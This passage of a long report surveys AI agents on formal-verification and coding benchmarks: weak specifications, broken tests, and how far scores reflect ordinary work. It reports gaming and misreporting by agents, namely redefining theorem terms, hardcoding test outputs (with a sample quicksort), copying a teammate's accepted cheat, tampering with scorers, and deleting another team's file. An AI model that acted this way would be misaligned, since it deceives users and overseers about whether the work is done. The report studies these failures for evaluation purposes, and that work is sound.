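| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | all 77 AlgoVeri tasks | 10.7% |

The tool limit is one likely reason. In the VeriContest study, agents could run Lean any number of times between official checks. Some AutoSpec programs are also long, and even Opus 5.5 proved only half of the longer ones, which averaged 289 lines of Rust.

Another reason is unfamiliar material. Opus 5.5 could use theorems from Lean's main mathematics library without opening most of the files that contained them, but it had to search for theorems in Aeneas, the library for reasoning about translated Rust code. Li and Wang gave DeepSeek a guide with useful theorems and templates for proofs about loops, then let it retry the 142 tasks it had failed. It completed 34, raising its total from 17 to 51. They didn't have it retry the tasks without the guide, so some of the gain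 may be due to luck. Even with the guide, DeepSeek proved none of the 34 graph algorithms correct.

Skill at proving mathematical theorems doesn't fully carry over to proving programs correct. By late 2026, AI systems had produced Lean proofs of major mathematical results, including GPT-6 Astra's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations for fluid flow can blow up. Li and Wang compared that proof with Opus 5.5's proofs about programs. Splitting a goal into cases made up 28% of the steps in the program proofs but 12% in the mathematical one, because each branch and loop in a program creates more cases. The mathematical proof used more intermediate claims. In the program proofs, the largest tenth of the theorems contained almost half of all the steps, and most of these theorems were about loops, recursion or invariants.

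Whole projects are even harder because the proofs depend on one another. In August 2026, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes per project to write all the code and Lean proofs for 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total. GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort met 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left, usually because the agent had not found an invariant that several of them needed. Newer models may do better, and some agents were still writing proofs when time ran out.

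### When an accepted proof doesn't count

Lean can accept a file that doesn't prove what the task requires. An agent may leave a gap marked `sorry`, add an assumption, or change a definition so that the theorem means something else. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives the example of an agent redefining "x is the greatest element of the set" as "x is in the set", which makes the theorem much easier to prove without changing its text. The late-2026 studies above therefore check that the original statement is unchanged and that the proof relies only on Lean's standard assumptions.

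These checks can change the score. On 100 tasks from existing Lean projects, Claude Opus 5 at xhigh effort solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules but only 89 under the stricter rule about assumptions. Some of the projects' existing theorems already depended on gaps or extra assumptions, so failing the stricter rule on the other 11 doesn't mean the agent cheated.

The scaffold made an even larger difference in Lwin's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved 93 tasks in Codex and 67 in OpenCode, another coding agent.

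### Turning ordinary tests into theorems

Most of these benchmarks use textbook algorithms, competition problems or software written to be verified. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its tasks from ordinary software, starting with 7,413 different property-based tests from 497 public Python projects.

A property-based test already contains most of a specification. For quicksort, the test's two assertions were also the two clauses of the formal specification. To turn that test into a proof task, an agent rewrites the quicksort function in Lean and states each assertion as a theorem about every list, leaving the proofs blank. If Lean rejects the file, the agent sees the errors and tries again. When the Python code uses a database or a clock, the agent represents the database or clock as an unknown component, and the theorem has to hold however that component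 behaves.

The translation succeeded for 2,623 of the tests, or 35%. Failures included type errors, references to things that don't exist in Lean, and recursive functions that Lean couldn't confirm would end. The agent often produced several versions of the same test, so the benchmark has 9,415 tasks, with an average of eight theorems each.

Many of the translations are only loosely faithful. Dougherty and colleagues scored each one by how well its inputs, types, generators, assertions and supporting functions matched the original, and the median score was 0.65 out of 1. In 41% of the tasks, the Lean file has only a placeholder for the function under test, so a proof can't show that the real function is correct.

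A high score doesn't guarantee a good translation either. One original test concerned a collection of alerts in which a new alert replaces an old one with the same reference. The test's generator produced only alerts with different references. The agent turned the collection into a simple list in Lean and stated that adding alerts to it one at a time gives back the same alerts. This theorem is true, and the translation scored 0.75. But the agent left out the replacement rule, which changed f in the earlier formula for property-based tests, and it dropped pre(x), the condition that the references differ.

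The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on 100 easy and 100 hard tasks. On average, the models solved 70% of the easy tasks and 49% of the hard ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had labeled the tasks easy or hard by predicting whether an agent would succeed, and about 70% of its predictions were right when checked against Sonnet 4.6. All three models are older than the ones that completed AlgoVeri and VeriContest, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

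### Proving a theorem and choosing one

An agent asked to "verify this program" must first decide which behaviour matters, which inputs are valid and how to express both in logic, and the verifier can't check whether those decisions were good. An agent that is given a specification doesn't have to make these decisions. In Eureka, the agent also knew in advance that the theorem was supposed to be provable.

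The original VeriContest results show that these are separate abilities. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 92% of the problems and an acceptable specification for 48%, but proved a given program correct for only 14%. The later study removed the weakness in proving for these problems, but it supplied the specifications, so it provides no new evidence about how well agents write their own. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), which tests models on specifications they write themselves, warns against assuming that success at one implies success at the other.

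Agents can sometimes discover that a supplied specification is wrong. Ganguly and colleagues' agent completed the proofs for 188 of the 189 tasks in another Lean benchmark, VERINA, and then proved that the last theorem was false because it lacked a necessary condition on the input. The same approach wouldn't have exposed the flaw in the theorem about alerts, because that theorem is true.

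## Does code that an agent has verified do what was wanted?

The high success rates in the previous section came from tasks that supplied the specification. When an agent writes the specification too, a verifier may accept a program that doesn't do what the user asked for.

### A maximum function that returns 0

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate the problem with the task of returning the largest number in a list. In Dafny, their example looks roughly like this:

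```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
  result >= 0
}

method Maximum(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

MaxCorrect is a predicate, a named condition that is either true or false. Despite its name, it requires only that the result isn't negative. For the list [5, 3, 7] the method returns 0, and Dafny accepts the program because 0 ≥ 0.

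A correct specification needs two conditions. The result must be in the list, and no element may be larger than the result. The table shows which results each condition allows for [5, 3, 7].

| Condition | 0 | 5 | 7 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result isn't negative | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The result is in the list | no | allowed | allowed | no |
| No element is larger than the result | no | no | allowed | allowed |
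| Both of the last two | no | no | allowed | no |

The condition in MaxCorrect is also too strong for some lists. The largest element of [-5, -3] is -3, which is negative, so Dafny would reject a program that always returned the right answer.

A verifier establishes that, for every input that satisfies the precondition, the program's output is one the specification allows. This guarantees what the user wants only if the specification allows no input-output pair that the user would reject. If it does allow such pairs, it is too weak, and a wrong program can pass. If it excludes some pairs that the user would accept, it is too strong, and a correct program can fail. If no input satisfies the precondition, the verifier will accept any program.

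The user usually describes R in ordinary language, or doesn't describe it fully, so no verifier can compare it with S.

### Programs with nothing to prove

Vempaty and colleagues distinguish three properties that people often combine under the word "verified": the verifier accepts the program, the proof is linked to a stated specification, and that specification agrees with the informal requirement. The maximum function above has the first two properties but not the third. If the agent deleted the `ensures` line, Dafny would still accept the method, but MaxCorrect, however well written, would no longer constrain it.

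To see how often this happens, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 pipeline in which a model writes Dafny code that is then translated into Python. They ran it ten times on each problem in three sets of programming exercises. They checked whether each accepted program had any postcondition (an `ensures` line) and whether a postcondition used a predicate or function from a separate specification file.

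| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those, programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Of those, programs linked to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, almost 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked properties such as termination but had proved nothing about the programs' results. The pipeline's prompt probably explains much of this, because its example had no postcondition either. The example listed expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Most of the programs were nevertheless right, but the evidence for that is HumanEval's tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed.

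The 5.3% figure is better evidence of how little the proofs covered than the 1.9% figure, because a specification can be meaningful without the link the researchers checked for. An agent can write the condition directly in the `ensures` line. For example, the postcondition `r == 2 * x` fully specifies a method that doubles a number, but it fails the researchers' check. The check would also pass a predicate that is always true. Even a program with a postcondition, however, may have a trivial one.

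Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline, VCG, rejects any component without a link to a named specification. They used it to write Rust programs for two benchmarks and ran hidden tests on the fully verified ones. On MBPP-Rust, a set of short exercises, 124 of 1,080 verified programs failed (11%). On the LeetCode problems from a benchmark called VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (15%). Weak specifications are a likely cause, but some failures could also have come from mistakes in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

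The failure rate can also understate the problem, because a correct program can still have a poor specification. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which include checks of the specification.

### Running a specification on wrong outputs

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) describes how those checks work. A tool called Post2Exe turns a postcondition into an ordinary program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. The researchers run this program on correct outputs, which it should accept, and on wrong ones, which it should reject. In the table above, 7 would be a correct output and 0, 5 and 1,000 would be wrong ones. The researchers compare preconditions by trying to prove that the agent's version and the reference version imply each other.

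The wrong outputs come from running faulty versions of a correct program, as in mutation testing, and from altering correct outputs directly. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs. Post2Exe can convert about 85% of the reference postconditions, and people check the rest by hand.

The method also found 60 weak postconditions in the benchmark's own reference specifications. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 for both if the number is absent. The draft specification didn't rule out other negative positions, so it accepted the answer [-9, -8].

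The current version of VeriContest has 1,006 problems. Each model had one attempt per task.

| Model | Correct program | Correct specification | Proof for a supplied program and specification | All three from the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

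GPT-5.5's 92% for programs and 48% for specifications, given in the previous section, come from an earlier version with 946 problems.

Proofs were the main obstacle in May 2026, but Claude Opus 5.5 has since proved every theorem in a Lean version of VeriContest. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for only 57% of the problems, so its score for the whole job could not exceed 57% even if it could prove anything it stated. There seems to be no comparable result from late 2026 for writing the benchmark's specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues had Opus 5.5 rewrite 239 of the existing Verus specifications for their Lean-based tool, and their tests and reviews found no errors, but translating a formal specification is much easier than working one out from a description.

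Agents do better when they can test their drafts. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 581 problems from the competition site Codeforces, along with Verus, a command line and sample cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed all the hidden tests for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models scored between 51% and 58%. Gemini scored only 22.6% on VeriContest, but the two benchmarks use different problems and tests, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

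The hidden tests included "hacks", inputs that human competitors had designed to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed bad specifications that the site's official tests had missed. A language model asked to judge the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught, so a second model's approval is a poor substitute for running the specification against tests.

These papers use the same words differently. Xie and colleagues call a specification "complete" if no wrong program can satisfy it, while Agarwal and colleagues call that property "soundness".

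### Comparing a specification with a reference

Tests of a specification, like tests of a program, cover only some cases. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests might miss. They examined 13,716 files that language models had written for 762 Verus tasks. Tests on concrete inputs and outputs rejected 23.6% of the files that Verus accepted. Of those that passed, only 63.2% had a specification that Verus could prove equivalent to the reference.

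The other 36.8% weren't necessarily wrong, because a proof attempt can fail even when two specifications are equivalent, and sometimes the reference itself is wrong. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references and judged that 36 probably had defects. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. For each problem, the model reads a description, writes a specification in Lean without seeing the one a person wrote, and then proves that the two are equivalent. Next, it writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the human specification. The model gets credit only if both proofs succeed.

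The human-written specifications in CLEVER avoid revealing the program. For Fibonacci numbers, the specification defines a relation between n and the nth number by logical rules, which Lean can't simply run. A recursive function that computes the numbers would be an easier specification, but a model could copy it. In the original evaluation, no method solved more than one of the 161 problems.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tried CLEVER again with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, each in a coding agent. Claude did best, solving up to 59 problems under the original rules. The researchers then looked at why the agents failed on the others and concluded that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

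Many of the errors were slips in writing Lean. Fifteen specifications used "P and Q" where "if P, then Q" was needed. With "and", a rule about non-empty lists also requires every list to be non-empty, so no program can satisfy it on an empty list. CLEVER's specifications took an average of 25 minutes each to write and 15 minutes to review, so these errors weren't due to a lack of human checking.

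Claude proved its programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, so verification did not reveal those flaws. In many other cases, Claude reported that the specification was wrong, usually because no correct program could satisfy it. Trying to prove a program correct is therefore more likely to expose a specification that is too strong than one that is too weak.

In another 13 problems, the description allowed more than one reasonable interpretation, and the agents never chose the reference's. A user might, for instance, ask for the maximum of a list without saying what should happen if the list is empty. One specification might exclude empty lists and another might require 0. Neither is wrong, but they aren't equivalent, so CLEVER would reject one of them. *VERINA*, a similar Lean benchmark, had already criticized CLEVER for assuming that its references were sound and complete.

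The equivalence test can also succeed for a bad reason. If P and Q are two specifications, f is a program and x an input, CLEVER asks for a proof that

∀f: (∀x: P(f, x)) ⇔ (∀x: Q(f, x)).

If no program can satisfy either specification on every input, both sides are false for every f, and the statement is true even if P and Q have nothing else in common. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that satisfies each one.

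When the researchers counted any specification that seemed to be a valid reading of the description, Claude wrote one and proved that a program met it for 151 of the 157 feasible problems (96%). This is much better evidence of its ability than the 59, but the check was less strict. The agents judged whether their own specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's work and found its judgements reliable. The problems are also short, familiar functions.

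### Grading a complete Lean file

In *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a Python program and must write a complete Lean file with an implementation, tests, theorems and proofs, so it has to decide what is worth proving. The 884 tasks range from adding two numbers to security-critical code.

Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* announcement includes a task about a function that copies data into a fixed amount of space. The safe version rejects data that won't fit, and the vulnerable version doesn't check. A theorem that only restates what the function returns could be proved for either version. The reference file therefore includes a theorem that if the copy succeeds, the data were no longer than the available space. Even this theorem would hold for a function that rejected every copy, so a complete specification must also define when copying has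 to succeed.

To compare agents, Miranda and colleagues use the geometric mean

skill = (C × P × M)^(1/3),

where C is the share of files that Lean accepts, P the share of the agent's theorems that have complete proofs, and M a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the theorems match those in a reference file.

| Agent | C | P | M | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
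| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one call without tools | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Codex would score 0.45 on an ordinary average, mostly because its files compile. Compiling adds less to a geometric mean when the theorems are poor.

With tools and feedback from Lean, all of Sonnet 4.6's files compiled, compared with 31% without them, but its theorems matched the reference no better. This fits what Lean can check, since its error messages show whether a theorem is valid Lean and whether its proof works, but not whether the theorem is useful. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the prompt for the single call without tools included an example of a reference file.

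M is a rough measure. Another instance of Sonnet 4.6 assigned the ratings, and nobody calibrated them against human ratings. A different model's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with those of five people, but a rank correlation of only 0.38. The reference files have complete proofs for only about 57% of their theorems. An agent may also lose points for proving sensible properties that the reference doesn't contain. An M of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the agents' theorems were wrong. All these models are also several months old.

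### Should coding benchmarks require proofs?

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (2026), Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that benchmarks should require models to prove their code correct. Their main argument is that passing a finite number of tests can't show that a program is correct for all inputs. For any set of tests, some incorrect program passes them all but fails on other inputs.

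They also calculate the risk, using the same kind of calculation as for the generated inputs in PBT-Bench. If a bug affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. Well-chosen tests do better than random ones, but only for the kinds of bug that their author thought of. The binary search in Java's standard library had an overflow bug for nearly ten years because nobody had tested it on a large enough array.

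The history of benchmarks supports this argument. When researchers added more tests to HumanEval, about a third of the solutions that had passed turned out to be wrong. Researchers have also corrected SWE-bench several times. Amrollahi and colleagues expect this pattern to continue, because each stronger set of tests is still finite.

Their own measurements are weaker evidence. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write programs for VERINA and an earlier, 153-task version of VeriBench. If a program passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong.

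| Outcome | Opus 4.6, VERINA | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VERINA | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tests and proved correct | 15% | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Passed tests but proved wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed tests, neither proof found | 60% | 39% | 53% | 28% |
| Failed tests or did not compile | 25% | 61% | 28% | 71% |

The models found no program that had passed the tests and was provably wrong, and the researchers accept that most of the unproved programs were probably correct. The table therefore shows that these models were poor at writing proofs, not that the tests had missed many bugs. The researchers also acknowledge that a stronger prover would leave fewer programs unproved, and Ganguly and colleagues' agent has since completed the proofs for 188 of VERINA's 189 tasks.

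The researchers also formalized six real bugs from projects in SWE-bench. One was in a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, that lists the derangements of a list. A derangement is a rearrangement in which no element keeps its position. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so for [1, 0] it returned [1, 0], the unchanged list. The faulty code passed the existing tests, but it violates a short Lean specification requiring that no element stay in place.

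This shows that a specification can capture a bug that a project's tests missed. But the researchers wrote the specification after reading the bug report, when they could also have written a test for the bug. A property-based test of the same rule would probably have found the bug quickly, since a list of two elements is enough to trigger it. They selected the six examples from about twenty attempts. The SymPy specification is also deliberately incomplete, and a function that rejected every candidate would satisfy it.

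The obvious objection is that a proof shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Brando Miranda, who co-wrote the argument for proofs, argues in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) that nobody has to judge a proof once it is in Lean, but people still have to judge whether the theorem is the one they meant. Amrollahi and colleagues don't claim that proofs remove specification errors, and they would keep tests. They propose that experts review each specification once, when they build the benchmark, so that every model can be scored against it.

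CLEVER and VeriContest show that reviewing specifications is harder than it sounds. People had written and checked CLEVER's specifications, and half were arguably wrong. In VeriContest, checking postconditions against wrong outputs exposed 60 that were too weak. Even a benchmark that requires proofs therefore still needs tests, which are among the best ways to find mistakes in the specifications.

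Advocates of proof are right that only a proof can cover every input, however good the tests become. Proofs are most useful when the specification is much simpler than the program. For example, a function that finds the maximum of a list must return a value that is in the list and that no other element exceeds. Anyone can check those two conditions, and they stay the same however complicated or fast the code is. But a proof can't show whether the theorem it proves is the one the user wanted, as critics rightly point out. This matters most when an agent writes both the specification and the program, because one misunderstanding can affect both.

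The advantage of a proof also shrinks when the specification has to describe the whole computation. Thakur and colleagues ran into this with MD5, a standard checksum, whose specification would have been almost the same as the program. Parts of Zstd present a similar problem. An agent that misread the order of the bits could put the same mistake into its specification and then prove its decoder correct. Decoding a file made by the official Zstd program would expose the error.

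## Do benchmark scores show how agents test in ordinary work?

Benchmark scores mostly don't show how agents test in ordinary work. The best-known coding benchmarks run hidden tests on the finished program and ignore any tests the agent wrote. TestSuiteBench and PBT-Bench do score agents' tests, but their prompts ask for tests, and everyday requests for a feature or a repair may not. Benchmarks avoid several weaknesses of anecdotes because they fix the tasks and the scoring in advance, but their scores can still be a poor guide to ordinary work, and some scores are wrong.

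### Code that passes the tests but isn't finished

In August 2025, METR compared the results of hidden tests with a review of everything an agent had submitted. The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

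The researchers then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged without further work.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
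| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

All four submissions that passed the developers' tests had inadequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 more minutes to finish each one, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken.

None of the four submissions was ready to merge, but a sample this small is compatible with up to 53% of such submissions being ready, by the calculation used earlier for perfect records. METR's own staff reviewed the submissions, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. The agent tested was from early 2025.

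In METR's next study of the question, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers don't always agree about what to accept, so the four also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

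Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the hidden tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but some broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

This study can't show whether the agents' own tests had improved, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The agents' prompt hadn't asked for proper tests. The acceptance rate would probably have been lower still under a project's normal rules. On the other hand, each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, and METR expects better prompts would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

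### What the score leaves out

In *Position* (June 2026), Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Hidden tests check local behaviour but can't detect whether the agent reused existing code, chose sensible abstractions or respected the project's design, so an agent can pass every test with a patch that a reviewer would reject immediately. Tests taken from one developer's fix may also require that developer's choice of functions and names, and so reject other solutions that work. Gorinova and colleagues would replace such tests with property-based tests or comparisons between several implementations.

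They also object to treating a score as a property of the model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode and 58.0% in Claude Code. The two entries may also have used different effort levels, so the scaffold may not account for the whole 22-point difference.

Gorinova and colleagues' third complaint, the most important for testing, is that a single score for the whole job can't show which part of the work went wrong. A team that wants better tests needs to know how good the tests were. They recommend scoring the parts separately in addition to the overall score. In NS2, their system for coordinating several agents, they use mutation testing to check the tests that the agents write.

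The paper's argument rests mostly on other people's measurements, and its authors work at Tessl, a company that has published its own evaluation frameworks. They accept that a score for the whole job reflects real use, and they want to supplement it. They also concede that the hardest problem, stating what a good solution must do without prescribing how, is unsolved. The many flawed specifications in CLEVER suggest that even careful experts will often get this wrong.

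### Rankings that depend on a few tasks

Luu criticises benchmarks from a user's point of view. One of his examples is DeepSWE, which has about 100 tasks that an agent either passes or fails. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, each combination of model and effort level runs the full set four times. Luu found that the best models passed most of the easy tasks all four times and failed most of the hard ones all four times, so the few tasks in between decided the ranking.

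Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks. Both solve the same 60 and fail the same 25. Of the other 15, A solves nine and B solves the remaining six, so A leads by 69 to 66. If the benchmark's makers had replaced two of A's nine with two tasks that only B can solve, B would lead by 68 to 67. Running each task more often wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from which tasks the makers happened to include.

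Different benchmarks produce contradictory rankings. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same, and both were ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) has 100 tasks based on pull requests from 12 production repositories. Fable 5 came first on it and Opus 4.8 second, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5. Luu saw a colleague who believed Anthropic was far ahead cite Senior SWE-Bench as confirmation, but someone who believed the opposite could have cited DeepSWE.

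Both rankings may be correct for their own tasks. Luu argues that he could use a summary ranking to choose a model only if its tasks matched his own work in kind and proportion, and if he had to use one model for everything.

Even a benchmark that seems to match the work can mislead. In Luu's small Game AI task, Opus did substantially better than GPT. But when he directed the same models through a much longer effort to build a strong board-game player, GPT needed less correction, because Opus kept inventing explanations for what had gone wrong. A result from a single prompt may therefore not carry over to supervised work on a similar problem, though one anecdote can't show that the benchmark was wrong about most such projects.

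### A scoring error that looked like a finding

A benchmark's numbers can also be wrong. Endoh's ai-coding-lang-bench had Claude Code write a small version-control program, minigit, in many programming languages. The only failures in 600 runs were in Rust and Haskell, and Endoh suggested that difficult languages may add to an agent's work. Luu checked how the benchmark scored the programs and found another explanation for Rust's result.

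One test looked for the program in the wrong folder, where no file existed. The agent in the first Go run worked around this by creating a link there to its own program. The link remained after that run ended.

| Program being scored | What the test ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rust programs, before the link existed | nothing | fail |
| First Go program | the first Go program | pass |
| Every program scored later, in any language | the first Go program | pass |

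The Rust programs failed because they were tested before the link existed, and programs tested later passed this test without running. When Luu scored the Rust programs properly, they passed every test.

Two other tests couldn't fail in the way their author intended. One was supposed to check that a new commit recorded the right parent, the commit it was based on. In Python, its logic would look like this:

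```python
if commit_succeeded:
    if parent_is_correct:
        report("pass")
    else:
        report("pass")    # should be "fail"
else:
    report("fail")
```

A program that recorded the wrong parent would pass. The mistake affected every language's score, and nobody could have noticed it from the scores alone.

### Programs written to pass the tests

Endoh's agents could also read all the tests, and many of their programs passed every one while leaving out large parts of the specification. The tests may simply have been too thin. But an agent that can see the tests can also write code that satisfies them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that knew the two example lists from the start of this report could submit this:

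```python
def quicksort(items):
    if items == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if items == [5, -1, 0]:
        return [-1, 0, 5]
    return items
```

It passes both assertions and sorts almost nothing else. A hidden test with any other unsorted list would expose it.

Luu saw this happen when he asked agents to reimplement Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. He gave them one set of tests and kept another hidden. Several agents scored 100% on the visible tests with code that was too brittle to be useful. Some had copied expected outputs into the program. Others had built the program around the structure of the tests, so it could handle close variants but little else, and Luu found it hard to say where cheating began. Telling the agents not to cheat didn't stop the blatant cases. When he told them that hidden tests would decide their score, they did worse on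 the visible tests and substantially better on the hidden ones, though he doesn't give the figures.

A small change to an agent's instructions can also make cheating more common. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Working alone, agents using GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule 7% of the time. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Many programmers send a similar message when they tell an agent to keep going until the tests pass.

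Models differ a great deal. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat if they could see that it had been accepted, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

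| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than gaming tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios that include tampering with a scoring program and other ways of overstepping a task. In one, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures are good evidence that models differ in how often they take forbidden shortcuts, but weak evidence of how often any of them would special-case a test.

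Hidden tests don't prevent every kind of cheating. The US standards agency NIST reports that agents working on SWE-bench Verified found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the developer's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts whose use software can detect, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether an agent cheated.

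### What can be checked and corrected

People found these faults because they could examine the benchmarks. Luu found the wrong path and the misplaced link in Endoh's published files, and could rescore the Rust programs. Nobody can do the same with a developer's memory of an agent that wrote excellent tests.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives a larger example. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and within eight months the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them, and five software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34% of the 731. A separate review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 (27%). Some tests required details that were missing from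 the prompt, and others covered so little that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit also changes what the old scores mean. If only 70% of the tasks are sound and a model passed 80.3% of the full set, at least 10% of the set must be broken tasks that the model passed.

However, someone has to check a benchmark before its mistakes can be corrected. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro before auditing it, so anyone who used the scores in the meantime was relying on broken tasks. Outsiders also need access to the code and tasks to check them. Luu hasn't published the code for his language comparison, Snorkel AI keeps half of its tasks private, and Gray Swan keeps all of its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Secrecy also makes mistakes like Endoh's harder for outsiders to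 find.

### An evaluation a team could run

A team can avoid some of these problems by testing agents on its own work. Suppose it wants to know whether a paragraph about property-based testing in its standard prompt leads to better tests. It could take 20 past changes, restore the code as it was before each one, and give the agent the original request with and without the paragraph. Neither prompt should include a request for tests that the team wouldn't normally make, since the aim is to measure ordinary work.

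In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, ezyang suggests saving each task that a leading model fails, along with the version of the code at the time. This takes little effort and produces tasks of a useful difficulty, but it biases comparisons against the model that failed. If that model has a 50% chance of solving each task, it will solve about half of the saved ones on a second attempt, and so will a new model that is no better. The team should therefore run the old model again instead of counting its first failures.

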